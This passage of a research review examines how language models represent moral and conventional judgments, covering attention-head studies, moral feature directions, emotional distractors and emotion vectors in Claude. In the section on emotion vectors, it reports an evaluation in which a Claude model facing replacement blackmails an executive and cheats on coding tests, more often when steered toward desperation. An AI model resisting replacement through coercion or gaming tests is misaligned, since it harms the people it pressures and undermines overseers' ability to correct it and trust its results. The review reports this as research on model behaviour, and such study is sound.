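*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) offers part of the method by comparing a model's verdict on an action, given as an observer, with what the model does as the agent in a matching scenario. Models that do well on tests of moral judgment can still act destructively as autonomous agents with conflicting goals, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). To apply the method here, the scenarios would need rules like the ban on red clothing, with versions in which the authority lifts the ban. People would also have to answer the same items.

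The model's judgement of someone else's act matters most, because a model that obeys any instruction would also start helping once its developer allowed it. Testers should ask for that judgement with and without an objection from the user, and should ask both whether the act is wrong and whether it is acceptable. Huang and Zhang found that pressure pushed models towards answering "no" to either question. A model under pressure might therefore say that wearing red is not wrong and also that it is not acceptable.

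## Inside 14 models: one mechanism for theft, rudeness and risk

A model's answers about right and wrong can change when its developer trains it further or a user objects, so researchers have begun to examine the internal parts that produce those answers. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) found that all 14 language models they examined use the same parts to judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut, although the models can also distinguish the theft, a moral matter, from the other two.

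Earlier studies had found parts of a model that change how it completes a sentence like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", for instance from "wrong" to "justified". Such a part may not be specific to morality, because it could be responding to the sentence's moral subject, its request for a judgment of somebody's conduct, or the word "morally". Liga and colleagues set out to vary these three features one at a time.

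### The phrases and the annotators

The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in only a word or two, so that one is better than the other by some standard.

| Standard | Pairs kept | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground |
| Prudential (one's own interests) | 37 | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip |
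| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party |
| Aesthetic | 24 | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Epistemic (evidence and reasoning) | 24 | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| None (descriptive) | 40 | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought |

The important comparison is between the moral pairs and the prudential, etiquette, aesthetic and epistemic pairs, which are also normative, meaning they invite a judgment of what somebody did. In the descriptive pairs, something only turns out well or badly.

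Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing which kind each was meant to be. They chose the better version, said whether the phrase judged anybody's action, choice or work, and rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference depended on each standard. The researchers kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators agreed with them about which version was better and whether the standard was moral, non-moral or absent. Moral ratings averaged 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the other normative pairs. This is a much clearer contrast than in the vignettes researchers usually give to models, where, for example, keeping an old telephone counts as breaking a social norm.

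Each prompt contained a phrase followed by "is morally" or just "is". Two fixed sentences came first, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tyre bad, because without them a model rarely continues a bare "is" with praise or blame. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Seven were base models, and the other seven were versions of those models trained further to follow instructions.

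### One pair, step by step

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which each layer updates. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens into the current token's hidden state. When a model reaches the end of "Mocking a crying child at the playground is", for example, a head can bring in information about "mocking". The model then uses the last token's hidden state to compute the probability of each possible next word. Even the smallest Llama model in the study has 512 heads.

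The researchers scored each phrase by adding up the probabilities of 14 approving words, such as "right" and "acceptable", and subtracting those of 14 disapproving ones. They then used activation patching to find out what a single head contributes. They reran the worse version of a pair with that head's output replaced by its output from the better version. If the score changed, the head carried some of the information that separates comforting from mocking.

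The figures below are invented, but the procedure is the one in the study.

| | Crying child (moral) | Party host (etiquette) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the better version | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Score of the worse version | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Score of the worse version with one head's output copied in | −0.42 | −0.25 |
| Effect of that head | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Effects of all heads added up, ignoring sign | 1.60 | 1.00 |
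| That head's share | 5% | 5% |

This head accounts for a twentieth of the total effect in both cases, so its larger effect on the moral score (0.08, against 0.05 for etiquette) doesn't make it a moral head. The heads in the example all have larger effects on the crying child, on average. Real models also show this imbalance. In an earlier search with 73 moral pairs and 32 descriptive ones, between 86 and 100 percent of the heads in each base model had larger effects on the moral pairs. Liga and colleagues therefore compared each head's share of the total effect.

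### The same heads for every standard

They took the ten heads in each model that had looked most specifically moral in that earlier search. They then divided the heads' combined share on the new moral pairs by their combined share on the other normative pairs. A ratio of 1 means that the heads contribute as large a share when a model judges a rude or reckless act as when it judges a cruel one.

With the word "morally", the ratio was 1.00 across the 14 models (97.5 percent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without it, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the supposedly moral heads carried a slightly smaller share on moral pairs than on the others. The researchers had decided in advance that a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 was too close to 1 to call the heads moral. Even without the word, the heads carried four to five times the share of ten heads picked at random, so they do more than detect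 "morally".

The comparison with etiquette alone matters most for the moral/conventional distinction, and it gave nearly the same result, 0.95 with the word and 0.94 without. It rests on only 18 etiquette pairs, those for which at least four annotators clearly saw etiquette as the main standard. The intervals run from 0.86 to about 1.05, narrow enough to rule out a strong preference for moral content. However, the etiquette pairs are not ideal examples of convention, because a breach such as a guest avoiding the host may hurt someone's feelings, while wearing pyjamas to school need not hurt anybody.

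To check whether the earlier search had picked the wrong heads, the researchers chose ten new heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half, then did the same with the other normative pairs. With the word "morally", the heads chosen on moral pairs favoured moral pairs by a factor of 1.04, and the heads chosen on the other pairs favoured those pairs by a factor of 1.01. Without the word, the factors were 0.99 and 1.12. Neither search found a set of moral heads.

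The heads even seem to respond to good and bad events that are nobody's doing. At first they appeared to specialise in judging conduct, because they contributed about a fifth more on normative pairs than on descriptive ones. But all the descriptive pairs were about things, so the researchers added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads contributed as much on these pairs as on the normative ones. With it, their contribution was about halfway between those for normative pairs and pairs about things.

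This recalls Nichols's objection to Blair that people think earthquakes are bad but not wrong. The ten heads seem to handle badness of every kind, including bad luck. If a model also distinguishes bad from wrong, another part of it must do so.

### What happens without the heads

Activation patching shows that a head can change an answer, but not that the head is necessary. Liga and colleagues tested this by replacing the output of each of the ten heads with its average over many prompts, which removed the heads' information about the particular phrase. With "morally" in the prompt, the typical model lost 23 percent of its preference for the better version on moral pairs and 28 percent on the other normative pairs. Doing the same to ten random heads reduced the preference by about 1 percent.

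They repeated the test on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a public benchmark of moral judgments written by other researchers. The acceptable scenarios include training an enormous dog to shake hands, and the unacceptable ones include smothering a crying baby. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39 percent, depending on the prompt, compared with 1 to 3 percent for random heads.

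Removing the heads made the models' judgments less emphatic but mostly kept the scenarios in the right order. In the version with "morally", a randomly chosen acceptable scenario scored higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one 90 percent of the time before the removal and 86 percent afterwards. The result shows that the heads matter for text the researchers didn't write, but not whether they are specific to morality, since every ETHICS scenario in the test concerns morality.

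The heads also mattered less when the researchers avoided words of praise and blame. In this test, they labeled the two versions of a pair A and B and asked the models to complete "I choose Option". On moral pairs, removing the ten heads did more damage than removing any of 20 random sets of heads in only 6 of the 14 models. So the shared mechanism may partly be one for producing words like "good" and "wrong".

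### Features that respond to the word "morally"

Researchers also look for moral content with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as the sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned set. A feature that is active for moral sentences and inactive for neutral ones appears to represent a moral concept.

Most of the features that Liga and colleagues found this way responded to the word "morally". A prompt about a harvest after steady rain that ended, nonsensically, in "is morally" activated them almost as much as a moral phrase did. Across descriptive phrases with that ending, their activity was 70 to 99 percent of its level on moral phrases with the same ending. Without the word, they were nearly inactive even for moral phrases. "Ethically" activated them about four fifths as much as "morally" did, "socially" about half as much and "logically" about a third.

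This clearly shows surface learning in the autoencoders used to measure the models. A researcher who tested their features only on moral sentences ending in "morally" would have thought the features detected moral content. The result is weaker evidence about the models themselves, because the autoencoders captured very little of the change in the hidden state between the two versions of a pair and may have missed features that follow the content more closely.

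### Knowing that it is a moral matter

A model with one mechanism for every kind of badness might be unable to tell the kinds apart. To test this, the researchers followed each phrase with "is a matter of" and compared the probabilities of words for the five standards, such as "morality", "safety" and "manners". They first gave the models five example sentences to show what sort of answer was expected. The models ranked the annotators' standard first for 81 to 92 percent of the phrases, depending on the model, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

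The models could have done this by recognising topics, since crying children appear more often in moral sentences than in advice about camping. Liga and colleagues therefore wrote 23 sets of "twins", which differ in who bears the consequences. In one set, a driver sets off without fastening either a child's seatbelt, which is a moral matter, or their own, which is imprudent. In 84 percent of the twins, the models gave the moral words a higher probability when someone else bore the consequences. This is fairly good evidence that they track more than topic, although language models rather than the annotators checked these pairs. The study had no similar twins for etiquette.

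The models' verdicts also reflected who was at risk, but less consistently. In 11 of the 28 combinations of model and prompt, the model preferred the better version more strongly when the harm fell on other people, and in none was its preference reliably weaker. The children in Killen and Smetana's review likewise judged harm to others more severely.

A model can use one mechanism to judge both moral and conventional acts and still distinguish the two categories. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one for how good the act is and one for whether the matter is moral. Comforting the child might be (5, 1), mocking the child (−5, 1), greeting the host (4, 0) and avoiding the host (−4, 0). The model would use the first number to complete "is" for all four acts, and the second to complete "is a matter of". Setting the second number to zero would stop the model from classifying mocking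 a child as a moral matter, but it would still call it bad.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and the category corresponds to a direction across many of them. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers found the direction associated with words such as "morality" and either removed it or replaced it with that of another standard. In seven of the eight, the preference for the better version of a moral pair weakened by 2 to 11 percent, while other preferences weakened less or not at all. So the models partly use the category to judge moral pairs, but most of the preference remains without it.

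By contrast, a single direction for good and bad affected verdicts on moral, normative and descriptive phrases alike. Liga and colleagues computed it from non-moral normative pairs. When they added it to the hidden state for other pairs, all 14 models gave more favourable verdicts on all three kinds of phrase. This direction looks rather like the single badness score that could let a program pass the usual moral/conventional task. The models also have the category, but it is unclear whether they would use it when it matters.

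### The question the heads did not face

Psychologists dispute whether morality is a separate domain in people, and Liga and colleagues take no side. They found that models judge cruelty and rudeness with the same heads, but this result doesn't test Turiel's distinction. The study only tests whether models find an act good or bad, which corresponds to the first question of the moral/conventional task. Turiel's distinction depends on the later question about permission.

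In the two-number example, a model answers the permission question correctly only if permission changes the first number when the second is 0 but not when it is 1. A category that contributes 2 to 11 percent to an ordinary verdict could contribute far more to this answer. One could test this by adding a permission to each phrase, such as a host telling guests not to bother greeting him, and then removing the category direction. If the model used the category, removing it should make the model treat permission to mock a child like permission to skip a greeting.

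Another limit is model size. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current systems have, and the researchers removed the category direction only in models of up to 3 billion. They also gave the instruction-trained models plain text to complete, so the results don't show how those models answer in conversation. The ten heads account for only about a fifth to a quarter of the preference. The researchers looked for something specifically moral in the rest and found small groups of neurons, the units that process each token's hidden state between rounds of attention. Removing these neurons in four Llama models weakened moral preferences by 5 to 9 percent. But on the twins, it weakened the judgment about the driver's own seatbelt about as much as the one about the child's, so the neurons seem to respond to danger regardless of who faces it.

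### Directions for cruelty, betrayal and disrespect

Of the studies Liga and colleagues cite on moral content inside models, only the one by Yu and colleagues compares moral content with another kind of norm. It derives directions for the moral foundations from vignettes, and these directions separate moral content from a social-norm baseline. This result is compatible with the shared heads, because the directions correspond to the second number in the example and the heads deal mainly with the first.

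The separation is also modest. When Yu and colleagues applied the directions to Reddit posts, the moral posts lay between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations from the comparison posts in the base models. It isn't entirely clear what the comparison posts were, because Yu and colleagues describe them in some places as posts about social norms and in others as non-moral posts. If many had no normative content, part of the separation is between moral and neutral text, which are easier to tell apart than moral and conventional text.

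The directions could also reflect the tone of the vignettes, so Yu and colleagues ran a program that scores how positive or negative a text's words are. The moral vignettes were not uniformly more negative than the social-norm ones, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But tone may still have contributed, because authority, the easiest foundation to separate, had the most negatively worded vignettes, and loyalty, the hardest, had the most positively worded. The program also can't detect how bad an act is when the description is neutral.

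In all 14 models that Yu and colleagues examined, the directions for loyalty and authority were barely distinguishable. In 12 of the 14, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although moral foundations theory groups fairness with care. Care stayed fairly distinct in nearly all the models. In one Llama model, fairness was partly mixed up with social norms. The models seem to represent suffering separately from cheating, betrayal and disrespect, which they place closer together.

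Yu and colleagues also found that adding a foundation's direction to a model's hidden state raised the model's answers to questionnaire items about that foundation, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was nearly linear in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. When Liga and colleagues added the direction that distinguishes moral phrases from other normative ones, the models became more likely to call a matter moral, but their verdicts on every kind of phrase became less favourable. The two studies suggest that moral directions influence which considerations a model endorses and how it labels a subject, but don't control a separate moral verdict.

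### What the moral directions have in common

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, asked whether the directions for different foundations share anything. He trained one probe for each of six foundations on three OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using 32 moral sentences and 32 matched neutral ones for each probe. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's hidden state to decide whether a sentence is, for example, about harm. The weights define the direction for that foundation.

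The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the smallest model, the six moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees, so they were mostly distinct but slightly aligned. Six non-moral directions, for things like tense, topic and grammatical number, had an average cosine of 0.013, so they had almost nothing in common. The part shared by the moral directions appeared early in training, while the model was still learning to predict text, as we would expect if it comes from patterns in human writing.

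Reblitz-Richardson infers from the comparison with those other concepts that the common part is moral, but he acknowledges that it might instead be emotional or evaluative, since sentences about cruelty are also upsetting. Given what Liga and colleagues found, that alternative seems at least as likely. There is no obvious reason for tense and topic to share a direction, so a harder comparison would use six kinds of non-moral badness, such as rude, ugly and reckless acts. If those directions were as similar to each other as the moral ones are, the common part would probably represent good and bad in general.

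He also looked for the grouping that moral foundations theory predicts, with care, fairness and liberty on one side and loyalty, authority and sanctity on the other. He didn't find it, but his statistical test couldn't have confirmed it. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten.

### Bad deeds and bad grammar

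If a model uses much the same mechanism to judge every kind of good, one kind may interfere with another. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found this in some models. They wrote four versions of each of 17 sentences about acts ranging from very bad to very good, varying the number of grammatical errors. Separate groups of people rated the sentences for morality and for grammar, and the two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

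In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, this model gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to an equally correct sentence about paying for clean water in villages. Most of the models with public weights showed some confusion of this kind, including one with 72 billion parameters, while the closed commercial models did not. Grammar did not influence Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings, which matched people's almost perfectly.

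Liga and colleagues' sample included models of the same name and size, and every model in it could usually identify which standard a phrase involved. So moral badness may affect a model's judgment of something else even when the model can identify the subject as moral.

Cho and colleagues found a similar effect on prices, this time in closed models too. They added an object to each scene, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist, and asked the models for its economic value. In GPT-5.4 nano, the value ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with the morality of the act. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers compared the models' ratings with shop prices and didn't ask people to value the objects. In one scene, for example, someone who sells counterfeit cancer medicine has a clock on display, and a person might reasonably suspect that the clock is counterfeit too.

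To test whether moral content was causing the confusion, the researchers reversed the moral direction inside the models, and the ratings of grammar and price became more accurate. They chose reversal because removing the direction had not reliably changed even the moral ratings. Reversal is cruder than removal because it pushes the hidden state the other way, but the improvement suggests that the moral signal was interfering with the other judgments.

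Nobody has tested whether the same interference affects judgments about conventions. If it does, a model might say that a boy who has just hit somebody is wrong to wear pyjamas to school, even with the teacher's permission. Testers could check by changing what else the boy did while keeping the pyjamas and the permission the same.

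## Emotion in the prompt and emotion-like states in the model

If language models could tell moral rules from conventions without affect, that would count strongly against sentimentalism. This argument assumes that models have no affect, and recent research gives some reason to doubt that. Emotional wording changes models' moral verdicts, and Anthropic has found internal states in one of its Claude models that influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do.

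### Remorse, relief and a purebred puppy

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added emotions to 4,678 situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose situations that people disagree about, such as buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter. GPT-5.1 rewrote each situation with one of six positive emotions and again with one of six negative ones, so that the narrator buys the puppy "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models then rated every version separately, from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).

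The models also rated 1,008 claims about what people deserve, taken from the ETHICS benchmark. These come in groups of four. In one group, the narrator expects a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is their anniversary, because it is the narrator's birthday, because his brother has died, or because the narrator cheated on him. Only the first two claims are reasonable. Saim and Jiang used the same emotions with all four claims in each group, so they could count how often an emotion made the unreasonable claims score higher, on average, than the reasonable ones.

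| Model | Reddit rating with a positive emotion | Reddit rating with a negative emotion | ETHICS groups reversed (positive / negative emotion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
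| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

Positive emotions raised the Reddit ratings in six of the seven models, and negative emotions lowered them in five. Saim and Jiang report that emotion reversed up to 20 percent of binary moral judgments. That maximum comes from Llama-3.1-8B with negative emotions, and the judgments of more capable models changed much less. Emotions also narrowed the gap between reasonable and unreasonable claims in 18 to 58 percent of groups, but even random changes in the ratings would narrow the gap about as often as they widened it.

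Some of these shifts may reflect good judgment. The emotion belongs to the narrator, so it can be evidence about what sort of act this was. Remorse, an unpleasant emotion, raised the ratings, while relief, a pleasant one, tended to lower them. Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse indicates the narrator admits the wrong, while relief suggests the narrator expected trouble. A human judge might reason the same way when sentencing someone.

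Saim and Jiang argue that people don't show the same pattern. Four people rated 100 of the Reddit situations, and their average ratings were 3.82 without an added emotion, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one. But four people are too few to establish how humans respond. These people also rated all three versions of each situation, while the models rated each version in isolation, so the people could have noticed that only the emotion differed and ignored it.

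### A foul smell before the dilemma

A cleaner test uses emotional material unrelated to the act. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 30 short texts and 30 images, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. The texts described things like a nice picnic, getting ready for work, or a foul smell. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from their usual duties.

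They placed these distractors before moral questions and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. The questions included 1,367 choices between two actions (about half with an obvious right answer), 500 everyday acts to classify as good, acceptable or wrong, and 250 Reddit disputes. GPT-4.1 and three small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families answered them.

The texts moved the probabilities on the difficult choices by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. Unpleasant texts made the Llama model about 30 points less likely to choose the right action on the easy choices, and they made the Gemma model 48 points more likely to answer "wrong" on the everyday acts. The Reddit verdicts also moved, but in no consistent direction. GPT-4.1 shifted less than the small models, and images had weaker effects than texts.

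The neutral texts help show how much of this is due to emotion. On the easy choices, unpleasant texts lowered the probability of the right action by at most 9 points more than neutral texts did, so at least 21 of Llama's 30 points must come from having any irrelevant text before the question. But neutral texts made Gemma slightly less likely to answer "wrong", so the unpleasant content accounts for its whole increase.

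Gemma's harsher verdicts resemble the effect psychologists looked for in the filthy-desk experiments. The texts for the everyday acts addressed the model as "you", so they described the model that was judging the acts as smelling something foul. But people show little or no such effect, so a large one in a small model is unlikely to be a copy of human emotion. A simpler explanation is that unpleasant words make unpleasant answers more probable.

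Another possibility is that the model predicts what an upset person would do, which people can do without being upset themselves. Shaw and colleagues turned on written reasoning in the Qwen model and gave it a text about an untidy roommate before a moral choice. Its reasoning included the phrase "maybe the user is in a bad mood" and used this to predict how the user would act.

Sensitivity to emotional wording is weak evidence of emotion, because a program that subtracted a point for every unpleasant word would also be sensitive to it. Steady judgments don't show that emotion is absent either, since a juror can be horrified by a photograph and still set it aside. We therefore can't tell from GPT-5.1's small shifts whether it has affect.

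Asking models about their emotions raises a similar difficulty. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), four models played 4,068 simulated participants who watched one player divide 30 points with another. The participants could then give up some of their own points to reduce an unfair player's earnings to zero. They punished more often if they first had to report how pleasant and intense their emotion was, and in three of the four models this increase was larger than in people. Liu and colleagues call this causal evidence that emotion guides the models' moral decisions.

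It is causal evidence about the reports, but it doesn't show that an emotion-like state came before them. A model's report becomes part of the text from which it predicts its next words, so a model that has just written "−80" about an unfair split will tend to continue with a matching decision. Low scores don't show that a model lacks such a state, either. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) found that models beat humans on tests of understanding other people's emotions but scored lower on sharing them. That profile somewhat resembles psychopathy, but a model could also score low on sharing emotions because its developers trained it to say that it has no feelings.

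### Emotion vectors in Claude

Researchers can avoid relying on what a model writes about itself by changing its internal state. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, without using the word or a direct synonym. They averaged the model's hidden states over each emotion's stories to get a direction for that emotion, much as Yu and colleagues did for each kind of moral violation. They then removed patterns prominent in unemotional text and called the resulting directions emotion vectors.

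The vectors respond to more than unpleasant words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the prompts differed by only one digit.

Steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state, changed what the model did. In one scenario, the model plays a company's email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him 22 percent of the time. With a little of the "desperate" vector added, it did so 72 percent of the time, and with "calm" added it never did. In another experiment, the model had to write code for tests it could pass only by cheating. It cheated about 5 percent of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed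 "desperate" and about 70 percent of the time when they strongly increased it.

This is good evidence that emotion representations affect morally important conduct. It doesn't show that they affect moral judgment, because people can do what they think is wrong. In one transcript with "calm" suppressed, the model called its own plan blackmail and carried it out anyway. That recalls Cima's conclusion that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. Suppressing "nervous" also made blackmail more common, but there the model argued that it was ethically justified. Any parallel a sentimentalist might see with psychopaths' weak fear response would be poorly supported, since it rests on a few transcripts and nobody asked the steered model to judge someone else's blackmail.

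Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the "angry" vector was active when the model refused harmful requests, such as a request to design features that would addict children. This looks like moral indignation, though the activity could accompany the refusal without causing it.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) reports the closest experiment on moral verdicts. It used dilemmas in which breaking a rule would relieve someone's suffering. The researchers made the suffering more vivid, for instance by mentioning terrified screams, but left the outcome unchanged. Most of the 22 models became more likely to break the rule. People in a survey of 132 also became more likely to break it, by about 10 percentage points.

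Sauter and Schirmer then compared the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B with and without the vivid description, and averaged the differences into a single direction. Subtracting it cancelled the description's effect on 32 new dilemmas, and adding it strengthened the effect. So changing an internal state changed moral verdicts. But the average gave more weight to dilemmas in which the description had pushed the model further towards breaking the rule, so the direction may represent a readiness to break rules as much as a response to suffering.

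Steering can also change a model's answers by acting on individual words. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Sun and colleagues changed how often a model refused requests by raising or lowering its arousal, or emotional intensity. They suggest that the words models use to refuse are low in arousal and negative in tone, so the steering makes those words more or less likely. "Wrong" is also a negative word, so a model steered towards an unpleasant emotion might say it more often without judging anything differently.

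### Representing an emotion and having one

A model can represent emotions without having any, just as a novelist can know what desperation makes people do without being desperate. The evidence that models represent emotions is strong. Several teams have found that different models represent them in similar ways, separating pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones and intense from mild. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with these representations worked in all nine models tested, including GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. If having such representations were enough for having emotions, even a model that simple would have them.

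A stronger claim is that some state in the model functions as an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues hold this view and call such states "functional emotions", but their own results limit what the term can mean. The same vectors are active for the emotions of the user, a fictional character and Claude, and they track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to one character and found no convincing evidence of one. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that evidence of a model's own affect would have to include states that track the system's own history, beyond the emotion concepts it learned from human text.

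In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think an emotion both interprets a situation and reorganises how the mind deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and the effect lasts for a while. They do not think a model needs a body or even conscious feeling to have emotions. They accept that Claude does some of the interpreting but see no reorganisation, since each pass through the network has the same fixed structure.

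That objection is premature, because a vector could narrow the model's attention to a threat even though the number of steps is fixed. Researchers could measure whether it does, since what attention heads pick up from earlier text depends on the hidden state. Goldenberg and Gross also object that human emotions vary from one occasion to the next, while Claude's vectors are consistent. But an average over 1,200 stories would look consistent even if the individual cases varied a lot.

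Peiris (2026) raises a more serious problem in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*. The "desperate" vector might represent a kind of situation, such as having few options left, which people happen to describe in emotional language. Peiris cites Anthropic's published results on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and vectors for negative emotions made them less common. A vector for perfectionism, which is a character trait and not an emotion, also made them less common. These results make sense if the vectors put the model in a situation that calls for either care or decisive action. A defender of the emotional interpretation can reply that different emotions also have different effects in people, but Peiris answers that this makes the interpretation hard to refute.

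Nucci and Turiel's preschool observations had the same ambiguity, because they couldn't show whether a playmate's crying upsets a child or only informs her that someone is hurt. A vector that becomes active when a story has a victim could likewise be the model's counterpart of distress, which sentimentalism requires, or it could only represent that somebody is hurt.

The lack of a lasting state in the model doesn't rule out a counterpart to the unpleasant reaction in Blair's theory, which can also be brief. A state that lasts for a few words could play the same role if it changes the verdict.

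### Whether anything is felt

Whether a model feels anything is a further question. Shanklin's *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited such treatment of its models in October 2026. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour against its Claude AI* (2026) notes that the policy does not explicitly cite the models' welfare. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026), Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer.

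The steering experiments can't settle this disagreement. A state may change what a model does without the model feeling anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues say their work leaves the question of machine consciousness open. Emotional language can't settle it either, because a model trained on human writing would produce such language whether or not it felt anything.

How much this matters depends on the version of sentimentalism. Blair's mechanism could work without being felt, so if Claude has a state with a similar function, Claude is not a case of moral judgment without affect in Blair's sense, even if Suleyman is right. On versions that require felt distress, such a state is not enough. If Suleyman is right, a model that passed the moral/conventional task would be a counterexample to those versions, unless their defenders denied that the model's answers were moral judgments.

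### Steering the permission question

None of these experiments tested the moral/conventional distinction, and no published study appears to have changed an emotion representation and then asked the model whether a teacher's permission would make hitting acceptable. The tools for such a study exist, and Anthropic's 171 emotions include "compassionate", "distressed", "guilty" and "disgusted", which cover the emotions in Blair's and Nichols's theories.

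Suppose researchers suppressed the "distressed" and "compassionate" vectors. If the model needs a state like distress to treat hitting as more than a breach of the rules, it should still call hitting wrong when the teacher forbids it, but accept it when she allows it. If the vectors affect disapproval in general, as the heads involved in judging both theft and rudeness seem to, the model should also become more lenient about wearing pyjamas when the teacher has forbidden it. If neither vector matters, the model should still call hitting wrong whether or not the teacher allows it.

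The answers would need neutral labels such as A and B, so that steering couldn't affect the model's choice through the word "wrong" itself. The researchers would also need to steer with unrelated vectors for comparison, because steering often has side effects. When Yu and colleagues steered models with directions for moral foundations, the models' answers about personal values and politics also changed.

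Even if suppressing distress made the model accept hitting when the teacher permits it, Peiris's objection would remain, because the distress vector might have carried the information that the child was hurt. The researchers could test this by asking the steered model what happened to the child. If it still answered that the blow hurt, but now accepted the hitting when the teacher permitted it, then the suppressed state did more than carry the information about harm.

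## What correct answers would show about a concept of harm

Suppose a psychopathic prisoner and a language model both answer that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it, and that wearing pyjamas is fine if she allows it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a prisoner means what he says, because they have different standards for a genuine moral judgment. A model would meet some of these standards more easily than others.

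### "Wrong" in inverted commas

R. M. Hare, one of the philosophers Turiel took his criteria from, pointed out in 1952 that people sometimes use moral words only to report what others think. A man may say he "ought" to call on his neighbours, meaning that people expect it, although he sees no reason to go. Hare called this an inverted-commas use of the word. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks psychopaths talk about morality this way, to manipulate people or to fit in. His evidence is that prisoners high in psychopathy had little or no automatic negative reaction to words like "murder".

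Tovar-Bohórquez (2026), in *Introduction to the Emotional Grammar of Psychopaths*, similarly argues that many of the verdicts psychopaths give are "second-order" judgments, which they construct from knowledge of the norms around them. To find out what a psychopath really judges, he would look mainly at how that person usually behaves in similar situations.

The inverted-commas argument often rests on motivational internalism, the view that anyone who judges that she ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. On this view, a man with no motivation to avoid hitting doesn't really judge that hitting is wrong.

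In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), the philosopher Adina Roskies argued that internalism is either too weak to be interesting or false. Her counterexamples were people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that May also discusses. These patients remain intelligent and reason well about practical matters, but they keep making bad decisions. According to Roskies, they judge correctly what they ought to do, but their judgment does not motivate them.

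Michael Cholbi replied that the patients have no moral beliefs. In *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006), Roskies answered that, given his own commitments, Cholbi can't explain the patients' behaviour unless they have moral beliefs. *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017) argues that the neuropsychological evidence doesn't support her account of the patients.

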